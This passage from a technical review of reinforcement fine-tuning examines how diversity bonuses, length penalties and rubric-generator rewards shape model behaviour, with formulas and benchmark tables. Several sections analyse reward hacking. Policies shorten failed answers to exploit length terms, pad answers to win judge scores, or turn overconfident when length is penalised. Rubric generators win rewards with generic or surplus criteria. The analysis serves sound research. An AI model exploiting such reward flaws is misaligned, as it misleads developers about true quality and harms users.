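The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model proposes hypotheses that fit some evidence, such as causal graphs consistent with a set of interventions. Each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers, so they could calculate the share a model found over many samples. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a KL penalty in every condition.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
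|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in coverage from any remedy for reinforcement fine-tuning discussed here. They also show that the KL penalty in those runs was not enough to preserve variety. But the measure counts only the valid answers a model finds, so the model may also have produced more invalid ones.

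In theory, the method leads to a policy that produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. This is ideal when every valid answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. With graded rewards, mediocre answers keep a large share of the probability. If one answer earns 1 and thirty others earn 0.3 each, the policy produces the best answer only 10 per cent of the time.

The method also requires a way to tell when two rollouts have the same outcome. If it treats 16 differently worded essays as 16 outcomes, each has a share of 1/16, every reward grows by the same factor, and the advantages don't change. For open-ended writing, a developer would need something like NoveltyBench's classifier to group equivalent answers. Group size also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the share of causal graphs found was 17.6 per cent with groups of four, 43.9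 per cent with groups of 16 and 25.6 per cent with groups of 32.

### One model with several roles

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, trains a model to give different answers under different role labels. During training, the same prompt goes to the model six times, with a system prompt that begins "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The six answers form a GRPO group, and the reward for answer $i$ is

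$$r_i=\lambda_q q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+\text{penalties}.$$

The quality term $q_i$ comes from a reward model. The diversity term $d_i$ is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer's quality passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no diversity reward. The threshold for each prompt depends on the scores of five answers from the untrained model. The penalties, which are zero or negative, apply to excessive length, answers in the wrong language and formatting faults.

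The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. On open-ended requests, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48; the strongest competing method reached 0.27. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18.

Quality fell on some tasks as diversity rose. On HypoBench, where models propose scientific hypotheses, diversity nearly quadrupled but quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80. With written reasoning switched on, diversity on NoveltyBench roughly tripled but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A version without the gate, which rewarded only diversity, produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy under the role prompts collapsed.

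An example in the paper shows that distance between answers is an imperfect measure of useful variety. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on best-book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but three of the titles began with "The Night", and a recent crime thriller among them fits the request much less well.

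Without a role label, the model gives a single answer. Training raised its average score in this mode from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent across seven general tests. Most of the rise came from two tests, on common sense and truthfulness. The original model already did much better on both with its reasoning switched on, so training may have taught it to use abilities it already had. With reasoning on, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3 to 83.9 per cent. MoDA gives varied answers only when a user or program supplies the role labels.

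### Preserving the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues start earlier, during pretraining. They use a language model to add short tags to the training documents for features such as topic, location and the people involved. The new model therefore learns to write a plausible set of tags before the text itself. The researchers also tag the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but they leave the tags out of the loss, so the model learns how to answer without learning which topics the examples favour. To write a story, the finished model first samples tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then writes text to match.

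Fine-tuning with tags prevented most of the loss of variety in the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters. The entropy of story features was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with tags. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.4 per cent after fine-tuning without tags and 62.3 per cent with them.

The main drawback is that the method requires a new pretraining run. Adding tags only during fine-tuning achieved much less, so the method can't repair an existing model. The tags also take the place of ordinary text in a fixed training budget, and a language model has to generate them for the whole corpus.

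The experiments stop at supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether the variety would survive reinforcement learning. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including the tags. If stories set in Baghdad scored slightly higher, the update would make the Baghdad tag more common, and the tags could collapse. Leaving the tags out of the reinforcement loss might prevent this, but this would need testing.

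### Asking for several answers

Some remedies change only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that attributes collapse to typicality bias, asks the model to list several answers with a probability for each, so that a program can draw one at random. A model that names its cat Luna in nine conversations out of ten may list Willow, Pepper and Biscuit when asked for several names. The model writes the probabilities as part of its text, and they needn't match how often it would give each answer without the list prompt.

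This prompting method uses extra tokens but requires no training. It can only bring out answers the model can still give. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, asking for several stories without stated probabilities didn't close the gap to base models. Another method tells the model to invent a random string and use it to choose an answer. In tests with Qwen3-8B in *Forty Shades of Blue*, it slightly raised diversity on one set of open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, it lowered diversity a little and cut quality from 4.90 to 0.46.

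### Charging for length

The most direct way to shorten outputs is to add a length term to the reward, giving $R+\lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter outputs. But an output can earn $S$ without succeeding at the task. If all rollouts for a problem fail, or all succeed, length alone determines the advantages. When all fail, as can happen on hard problems, GRPO therefore reinforces the shortest failure, and does so as strongly with a tiny $\lambda$ as with a large one.

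Li and colleagues report that additive length penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, because the policy learned to shorten its responses more easily than to complete the task. They were promoting an alternative, which is a reason for caution. DAPO's soft overlong punishment is also additive, but it improved accuracy. That penalty applies only near the token limit, so shortening most failed responses doesn't increase their reward.

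A common refinement penalises only correct answers. One version, which Li and colleagues used for comparison, sets the reward of a correct answer to

$$1-\lambda\,s\!\left(\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}\right),$$

where $s$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\bar L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of length in the group. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, so giving up early brings no benefit. But dividing by $\sigma_L$ causes a different problem. On an easy problem, all the solutions have similar lengths, so ten extra tokens can count as a large deviation. On a hard problem, where lengths vary by thousands of tokens, ten more make almost no difference. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest where there is least to cut.

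The results fit this explanation. With $\lambda=0.2$, accuracy on the hard AIME problems matched ordinary GRPO at about 41 per cent, but on the easier MATH500 it fell from 87.2 to 60.5 per cent. When asked to rotate the complex number $7+2i$ by 90 degrees, a model trained this way wrote one garbled line and answered $-2i$ instead of the correct $-2+7i$.

When length bias comes from a learned reward model, developers can correct the reward model, for example by estimating how reward varies with length and subtracting that trend. The policy can still write a long answer when the content warrants it. This correction doesn't help when the reward is an automatic check, because the check has no length bias to remove.

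### Group relative reward rescaling

Li and colleagues' own method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a length factor:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,L_i/\bar L}.$$

A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0, so making it shorter doesn't raise its score. At $\alpha=0.33$, the value for mathematics and code, a correct answer of average length gets 0.75, one of half that length 0.86 and one of twice that length 0.60. Because the formula compares length with the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, a few extra tokens don't lead to a large penalty when all the solutions are similar in length. The rewards must not be negative, because dividing a reward of −1 by a larger number brings it closer to zero, and a longer wrong answer would then score higher.

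The method can still give a good answer a negative advantage. At $\alpha=0.33$, if 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, a correct answer 1.5 times the average length earns 0.67, which is below the group's mean. Li and colleagues therefore aim to protect only typical good answers. At the start of training, they choose the largest $\alpha$ for which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. They also discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, since the answers would differ only in length.

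The chat models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained without written reasoning on a learned reward model. A judge scored their responses to two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
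| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard. GR³ kept the length almost the same, and the score was slightly higher. For the 4B model, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score by 6. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from verbosity, which is why scores need a correction for length.

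In these chat runs, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling an average answer's length lowered its reward by only about 0.0013. Such a small penalty may have been enough because Li and colleagues pass the raw reward through an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1. Early in training, one extra point of raw reward can add 0.23 to the final reward, far more than doubling the length takes away. When an answer is already six points better than the reference answer, another point adds only 0.0016, so length and quality matter about equally. This would fit what happened in training, where responses first grew longer and then shrank as the reward levelled off.

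On reasoning tasks, GR³ shortened answers with little or no loss in performance. A 7B model trained with GR³ scored 60.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 per cent and 11,079 tokens under GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR³ scored 41.6 to GRPO's 42.4 and used about a third fewer tokens. Li and colleagues call the method lossless, which is fair for most of these results, but only when $\alpha$ is well chosen. At $\alpha=1$, answers became much shorter and most of the benefit of training disappeared.

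### When correcting one bias produces another

A policy that can no longer increase its reward by writing more may learn to increase it in another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four models for 600 steps at each of three settings of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8.

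The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models also expressed more confidence in their answers and became less accurate on TriviaQA, where they answer factual questions in their own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

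Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism could contribute, in which the policy drops caveats, and any reasoning before the answer, just because they add length. At $\lambda=4$, a 25-token caveat has to raise the reward model's score by a full point to offset the length penalty. One could test this by asking the original model for equally short answers and checking whether it sounds as confident. The harm to users is the same under either explanation.

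The researchers classify the outcomes of a correction by its effect on other biases and on the true reward, meaning the quality developers actually want.

| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify their length penalty as harmful substitution. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in such a set and subtracts that effect, so any later test on the same set will find no such dependence. But a trained policy writes different responses, and the reward may still depend on length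 among those, or depend more on something else.

Evaluating the trained policy's own outputs and tracking several biases at once can separate these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to confirm success, though that doesn't mean they failed. GR³, for example, kept answers short and raised the judge's scores, but those scores alone can't rule out a shift towards overconfidence.

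### Diversity and length together

Most of these experiments measure either diversity or length. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to addressing both, because its reward includes a bonus for diversity and a penalty for excessive length. Diversity rose, but the paper lists verbosity as a remaining problem. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers even for simple questions, and a uniform length penalty was too weak to offset this.

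The effect was clearest in GLM-4-9B, which learned to open its answers with needless preambles. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and deleting the preambles raised it only to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the loss. The reward design may have made the problem worse. The quality gate relies on the same reward model, so a longer answer could pass the threshold more easily and then receive the diversity reward too.

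*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* uses a length penalty to hold length steady, which makes it easier to tell a gain in diversity from a change in length.

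## How is a rubric generator trained, and what does its reward encourage?

A rubric generator usually learns from pairs of responses with a known preference. It writes a rubric for the prompt, a judge scores both responses with that rubric, and the generator receives a reward if the preferred response scores higher. This teaches the generator to write criteria that separate better responses from worse ones. The reward doesn't require the criteria to cover the task or to be specific to the prompt, and adding more criteria can increase the reward. Several designs add reward terms for quality, validity or size, but researchers have tested few of these terms separately.

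### One training step

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on rubrics from a stronger model, which teaches the generator the format, and then use reinforcement fine-tuning. Suppose the prompt is the houseplant question. The preferred answer gives overwatering as the cause and explains how to check the soil. The rejected answer also gives overwatering as the cause, but lists other possible causes instead of explaining how to check the soil. The generator receives the question but neither answer, and writes four rubrics.

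| Rubric | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatering (3), checking the soil (2), other causes (2), plain language (1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Explains how to check the soil; uses plain language | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gives practical help; uses plain language | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Lists several causes; uses plain language | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

GRPO gives the two successful rubrics an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. The rubric about practical help would suit almost any question, yet it gets the same reward as the one about checking the soil. The most complete rubric produces a tie, so training lowers its probability.

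### Who trains the judge?

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the judge as well as the generator. The judge in their system, Rubric-ARM, reads both responses together and picks the better one. Training alternates between the two models. First, the generator stays fixed while the judge learns to pick the response labeled as preferred in the data. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator trains, and a rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The judge gives one verdict per rubric and always picks its most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the reward.

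Xu and colleagues train the judge first because they expect the generator's updates to be noisier than the judge's. Each prompt keeps one stored rubric while the judge learns, so only the judge's verdicts vary, whereas the rubrics also vary while the generator learns. Their proof that this extra variation makes the generator's updates noisier assumes that the generator's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's.

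Training both the generator and the judge carries a risk, although the paper doesn't report it as a finding. Because the judge earns its reward by naming the right winner, it could learn to do so regardless of the rubric. All rubrics for a prompt would then earn the same reward, and the generator would learn nothing. Rubric-ARM also rewards the judge for discussing every criterion before it decides, but its decision may still not depend on that discussion.

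*Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between training the judge and training the generator, but its judge scores each response separately. For each criterion, the score is the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". Requirements stated in the prompt ("hard rules") have a weight of 3, and general qualities ("principles") have a weight of 1. Average accuracy on ten sets of preference pairs rose from 69.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 73.1 per cent after the alternating stage. Both models changed during that stage, so the gain can't be credited to better rubrics alone.

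A fixed judge avoids this problem. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use one in their system, ReVeR, and let it run short programs to check requirements such as word limits. The judge marks each hard rule as met or unmet and scores each principle from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar p$, its total is

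$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}.$$

The principles together always add less than 1 to the score, so they affect the ranking only when two responses meet the same number of hard rules. The reward is 1 if the preferred response scores higher than the other, and 0 if it ties or scores lower.

### Rewards for more than the preference

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, train a generator for long research reports. They collected more than 5,000 queries, each with two reports that at least three experts compared. They kept only the two best reports for each query, because a rubric learns little from telling a strong report from an obviously weak one. The reward is

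$$R=\lambda_{\text{pref}}R_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_{\text{llm}}R_{\text{llm}}+R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The preference term is +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The format term is −1 if a program cannot read the rubric and 0 if it can. For the quality term, a judge reads the query and the rubric and rates the rubric's coherence, coverage and relevance. The two $\lambda$ weights set how much preference and quality count.

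Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, do without human preferences. A single model writes eight responses to a prompt, then reads them and writes four candidate rubrics. It has to find criteria that a fixed set of base rubrics and its own earlier rubrics have missed. A frozen copy of the starting model marks each new criterion as valid or invalid. Another frozen judge applies the valid ones to all eight responses. Each candidate rubric then earns

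$$R=\tilde\rho+r_{\text{meta}}+r_{\text{disc}}-p_{\text{num}}-p_{\text{len}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of the rubric's criteria that are valid, and $r_{\text{disc}}$ rewards criteria on which the responses differ. The term $\tilde\rho$ measures how well the rubric's scores agree with the other candidates' scores, and the last two terms penalize size.

Letting the generator read the responses makes it easier to find criteria that separate them. But Liu and Wang caution that criteria drawn from comparing responses may miss requirements that all of the responses meet or all of them violate. EvoRubric keeps its base rubrics in place throughout training, so they could still contain such requirements.

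### Why a winning rubric can miss the task

For a judge that marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), let $a_k^+$ and $a_k^-$ be the verdicts on the preferred and the rejected response, and $w_k$ the weight. The preferred response wins if

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(a_k^+-a_k^-)}{\sum_k w_k}>0.$$

A criterion that gives both responses the same verdict adds nothing to the sum. In the houseplant example, both answers name overwatering, so a rubric gets the same reward with or without the overwatering criterion, even though it is the most important one. If a developer later trains a policy with a rubric that lacks it, the policy can stop mentioning overwatering without losing reward.

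Liu and Wang say that telling two given responses apart is a different goal from fidelity to the task. They instruct the generator to write criteria that every acceptable response must meet, even if no two responses differ on them, but the reinforcement reward gives no credit for doing so.

Some rewards even discourage such criteria. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator that writes a new rubric at each turn of a supportive conversation. The criteria fall under three kinds of empathy, indexed by $d$, with weights $w_d$ that add up to 1. The preference reward is

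$$r_{\text{pref}}=\sum_d w_d\,\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{d,i}^+-s_{d,i}^-}{\tau}\right),$$

where $n_d$ is the number of criteria of kind $d$, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two responses' scores, and $\tanh$ keeps each value between −1 and 1. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly a growing gap approaches those limits. If one kind of empathy has a single criterion with a value of 0.8, adding a criterion on which both responses score equally cuts the average to 0.4. A win-or-lose reward would not have changed.

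The next table shows what each design does with a criterion that every response meets, if the other verdicts stay the same.

| Design | Effect of adding the criterion |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues; Liu and Wang | None |
| Jiang, Dong and colleagues | None on the preference, but possible loss of a bonus for brevity |
| Lv and colleagues | Possible rise in the quality rating |
| Guan and colleagues | Lower share of criteria that separate responses |
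| Huang and colleagues | Lower average margin |

Only the quality rating for research reports directly rewards coverage. It depends on a judge's opinion of the rubric, and the judge could be biased towards longer lists.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their preference reward doesn't ensure that the weights match the kinds of support in the preferred response, so they add a second reward for ranking those kinds correctly. The second reward corrects the priorities among the three kinds of empathy, but not omissions within each kind.

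### Why generic criteria can win

A generator that is not given the responses has to predict where they will differ. Suppose a criterion for accurate, practical advice favours the preferred response in 65 per cent of pairs, favours the rejected one in 20 per cent and ties in the rest. A rubric with that criterion alone has an expected reward of 0.65. Suppose also that a criterion about checking the soil separates only 20 per cent of the pairs for the houseplant question, but favours the preferred response in nine out of ten of those. Its expected reward is 0.18. The generic criterion has over three times the expected reward, even though the specific one is more reliable when the responses differ on it.

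The generator could also reuse the generic criterion for a question about a tax return. GRPO compares rubrics only with others for the same prompt, and none of these rewards measures how similar the rubrics for different prompts are. Losing diversity across prompts therefore doesn't lower the generator's reward unless its rubrics also start giving the wrong responses higher scores or, for research reports, the quality rating falls.

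Generic criteria sometimes favour the wrong response, and the reward then discourages using them. Jiang, Dong and colleagues give the example of a user asking how birding differs from bird watching. One response correctly says that birding is more active and committed. The other falsely claims that people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. A rival system's rubric had eight criteria, including conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. The false response met four and the correct one only two.

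RUBRIC-ARROW's rubric had three criteria and led to the correct choice, but the two responses got different verdicts on only one criterion. It required the response to directly address the user's question about the difference between birding and bird watching. With the topic changed, it would fit nearly any prompt. The judge marked it unmet for the false response because that response explained the difference incorrectly. The verdict therefore depended largely on the judge's knowledge of the subject, not on anything in the criterion. The rival rubric had a similar criterion, but its judge applied it literally and passed both responses.

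In this system, both the reward and the generator's instructions encourage generic criteria. The instructions require every criterion to be a "universal principle" and treat any that mention names, places, numbers or historical facts as invalid. The birding rubric doesn't follow this strictly, since it names the topic. Even so, a developer who found generic rubrics in such a system would need to check the instructions and the fine-tuning data before concluding that reinforcement learning was the cause.

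### Why extra criteria can pay

If a tie earns no more reward than a loss, it is worth adding any criterion that breaks ties correctly more often than incorrectly. Suppose each criterion has a 30 per cent chance of favouring the preferred response, a 20 per cent chance of favouring the rejected one and a 50 per cent chance of scoring them equally. If the criteria are independent and equally weighted, the chances of each outcome are as follows.

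| Criteria | Preferred response wins | Tie | Rejected response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |

In this example, ten weak criteria receive almost twice the reward of one. Ties are 34 percentage points less common, and the preferred response wins 29 percentage points more often. Combining many weak signals improves the judgment, but the reward keeps rising even when a developer might find the added criteria too vague to be useful. The gain would be smaller with real criteria because they overlap.

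In ReVeR, adding one principle to a rubric can break a tie and earn a reward. Suppose two responses both meet a rubric's two hard rules, so they tie at 2 and the rubric's reward is 0. If the generator adds a principle about general helpfulness and the judge gives the responses 80 and 75, their scores become 2.79 and 2.74, and the reward rises to 1. Liu and Wang link the lack of reward for ties to their trained generator's shift towards principles. The incentive to add principles is weaker in Rubric-ARM, because the judge has to name a winner even if the responses do equally well on the rubric.

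RUBRIC-ARROW reduces ties by scoring with the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which reduces the generator's incentive to add extra criteria. Jiang, Dong and colleagues tested this on pairs that yes-or-no scoring had left tied. On the InfoBench benchmark, the judge's probabilities favored the right response in 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, the counts were 68 and 67 out of 115. Scoring with probabilities always separates the responses, but on IFBench the separation carried almost no information about which one was better. A rubric still receives the full reward for separating them, however small the margin.

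### Does agreement reward similarity?

EvoRubric has no human preference to check its rubrics against, so it compares each rubric with the other candidates. A program computes the correlation between one rubric's scores for the responses and the average scores from the others. It sets negative correlations to zero and multiplies the rest by the share of valid criteria.

| Rubric | Scores for the four responses | Agreement reward |
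|---|---|---|
| Three similar rubrics | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.89 each |
| One different rubric | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

The different rubric may capture a real quality that the others missed, but it gets no agreement reward, and copying the majority would raise that reward to 1. The agreement term also affects later training, because only the rubric with the highest agreement can add criteria to the list used there.

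This suggests that the term favours similar rubrics and could reduce within-prompt diversity, though Guan and colleagues don't show that it does. Two rubrics can rank the responses alike for different reasons, and the instruction to find missing criteria and a check for redundant ones both discourage repetition. Agreement may also help filter out eccentric rubrics, though Guan and colleagues accept that it does not establish correctness.

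The agreement term helped the policy. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the full system with Qwen3-8B scored 45.1. It scored 40.8 without the agreement term and 38.9 without the reward for separating responses. Both of these scores are below the 41.6 the system reached when the researchers left out the generator's loss, so training the generator on an incomplete reward may be worse than not training it directly. On a second medical test, however, both incomplete versions did slightly better than the one without the generator's loss. These tests measure the quality of responses, so they can't show whether the rubrics became more alike.

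### Controls on the number of criteria

RUBRIC-ARROW counters growth with a small bonus for brevity. Call a rubric successful if it scores the preferred response higher. Let $K$ be its number of criteria, $K_{\min}$ the smallest number among the successful rubrics in the group, and $\bar K$ their mean. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1.1 & \text{if successful, } K=K_{\min}\text{ and }\bar K\ge 5\\ 1 & \text{if successful otherwise}\\ -1 & \text{if unsuccessful.}\end{cases}$$

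Suppose four successful rubrics have 4, 5, 6 and 7 criteria. Their mean is 5.5, so the shortest earns a reward of 1.1 and the others earn 1. The mean reward is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. If training divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the shortest rubric's advantage is +1.73 and the others' is −0.58. Without the division, the advantages would be only +0.075 and −0.025. Jiang, Dong and colleagues name GRPO as their algorithm but don't give their formula for the advantage.

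The bonus matters much less when the group contains failures. The next table assumes division by the standard deviation, and its last row uses the paper's group size of six.

| Group | Shortest success | Other successes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes, one failure | +0.65 | +0.54 | −1.73 |
| Four successes | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| Six successes | +2.24 | −0.45 | – |

As the generator improves, more groups contain only successful rubrics. In these groups, the number of criteria alone determines which rubrics become more likely, however small the bonus. Similarly, under a length penalty, length alone determines which answers become more likely when every answer is correct.

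The condition on the mean removes the bonus for brevity once successful rubrics average fewer than five criteria. A very short rubric can still earn the bonus if the others are long enough. For example, if four successful rubrics have 1, 7, 7 and 7 criteria, the mean is 5.5 and the single-criterion rubric gets it. The bonus affects length only when the number of criteria varies. If the generator always writes eight, every successful rubric ties for the shortest and earns 1.1.

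The generator can also get around a count of criteria by merging two of them into one long sentence. The main text of *Rubric-ARROW* describes a penalty on long or semantically redundant rubrics, but the rule above doesn't measure wording or redundancy. A separate 512-token limit affects only the longest rubrics.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues trained a version without the bonus. With single judgments, its average accuracy was 72.3 per cent, compared with 73.1 with the bonus. With a majority vote over five judgments, the figures were 74.3 and 75.6. Single-judgment accuracy was higher without the bonus on three of the ten benchmarks, although they say that removing it consistently hurts performance. The average gain from the bonus is small, and the comparison covers only accuracy, not how much the bonus shortened the rubrics.

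EvoRubric penalizes both too many criteria and overlong text, so it is harder to gain by merging criteria. It also keeps at most ten discovered criteria per prompt and drops the oldest when the list is full. The other terms in its reward already limit the value of long rubrics because they depend on proportions. For example, a rubric with one valid criterion has the same validity score as a rubric with six, and adding a doubtful seventh would lower that score. Guan and colleagues removed five other parts of the system one at a time but did not remove the size penalties, so their separate effect is unknown.

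## What happens to rubrics when their generator is trained by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning can make a generator's criteria more general without changing how many it writes. In ReVeR, the number and length of the criteria barely changed, but the rubrics agreed less with expert ones and left out more of each prompt's specific requirements. In EvoRubric, the stored criteria became more repetitive during training, although the storage rules may explain part of the change. Neither study compared how varied freshly sampled rubrics were before and after training, so neither shows that the generator's outputs collapsed.

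### The comparison in ReVeR

Liu and Wang compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter generator. The first had learned to imitate a stronger model's rubrics through supervised fine-tuning. They produced the second by training the first with GRPO, in one pass through 7,118 preference pairs with five rubrics per prompt.

They tested both versions on RubricBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote each rubric from the prompt alone. The test used 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts, many of which set explicit constraints, such as answering entirely in Spanish. The expert rubrics have about six criteria each. Each version of the generator wrote three rubrics per prompt, and an automatic matcher decided whether each generated criterion meant the same as an expert one.

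Here, recall is the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers, and precision is the share of the rubric's criteria that match an expert one. F1 combines the two with equal weight, as the FORK reward does at β = 1. For example, if two of a rubric's five criteria match two of the experts' six, precision is 0.40, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.36. In the table, "before" means after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

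| Measure | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 4.65 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.47 |
| Recall | 31.1% | 27.4% | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 39.0% |
| F1 | 32.1% | 27.0% | 46.3% | 38.1% |
| Hard rules, share of criteria | 48.2% | 37.8% | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied response pairs | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
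| Preferred response chosen | 52.7% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% |

The average number of criteria rose by 8 per cent on chat prompts and fell by 2 per cent on instruction-following prompts. Criteria were about 21 words long both before and after training, but F1 fell by about a sixth on both sets of prompts.

The reasoning that the generator writes before each rubric became less than half as long. Liu and Wang capped generated text at 4,096 tokens during reinforcement learning, about twice the length of a typical reasoning trace in the supervised data. If the reasoning was long, the text could be cut off before the rubric was complete, which may have led the generator to reason more briefly. Whether the shorter reasoning made the criteria more general is unknown.

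### General principles replaced specific rules

The total number of criteria per rubric stayed roughly steady during training, but rubrics came to contain fewer hard rules and more principles. Multiplying the share of hard rules by the number of criteria shows that a typical chat rubric went from 2.2 hard rules and 2.4 principles to 1.9 and 3.1. A typical instruction-following rubric went from 3.7 hard rules and 1.9 principles to 2.9 and 2.5. After training, almost every rubric contained at least one principle.

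This change in mix lowers precision, because principles match expert criteria less often than hard rules do. The match rate of each type can also change. Liu and Wang separated these two effects. They pooled all criteria instead of averaging over prompts, so the totals differ slightly from those in the first table.

| Source of the fall in precision | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| More principles, fewer hard rules | −2.0 points | −5.3 points |
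| Hard rules matching less often | −0.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Principles matching less often | −5.1 points | −3.5 points |
| Total | −8.0 points | −8.9 points |

The remaining hard rules were nearly as good as before, but the principles got worse. The principles' match rate appears to have fallen by roughly eight to ten points on both sets, based on dividing their contribution by their share of the criteria.

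The loss of recall came almost entirely from the missing hard rules. On instruction-following prompts, each rubric's hard rules covered 0.48 fewer expert criteria after training, and its principles covered 0.04 fewer, even though there were more of them. Rubrics then covered an average of 2.2 expert criteria on these prompts and 1.6 on chat prompts. For about 24 per cent of chat prompts, the rubric matched no expert criteria.

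The researchers counted an expert criterion as consistently dropped by the generator if at least two of the three earlier rubrics covered it and none of the three later ones did. On instruction following, the dropped criteria included writing only in capital letters, placing exactly six asterisks before the final summary and using the five-line rhyme scheme of a limerick. On chat, they included answering the question the user intended and not inventing biographical details. The generator also gained criteria on chat, which covered giving explanations and asking clarifying questions.

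The decline was concentrated towards the end of each list. On chat, the first criterion matched an expert one 46.9 per cent of the time before training and 45.3 per cent after it. The rate fell from 33.2 to 18.8 per cent for the fourth criterion and from 28.3 to 15.3 per cent for the fifth. ReVeR's rubrics put hard rules before principles, but hard rules in late positions also became weaker, so the shift from rules to principles does not explain the whole pattern.

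### The wording became less tied to the prompt

The vocabulary changed in the same direction. The next table gives the share of chat criteria that contain each word.

| Word | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurately | 1.9% | 7.2% | +5.3 |
| practical | 1.4% | 4.3% | +2.9 |
| organized | 1.2% | 3.9% | +2.7 |
| actionable | 1.4% | 3.8% | +2.4 |
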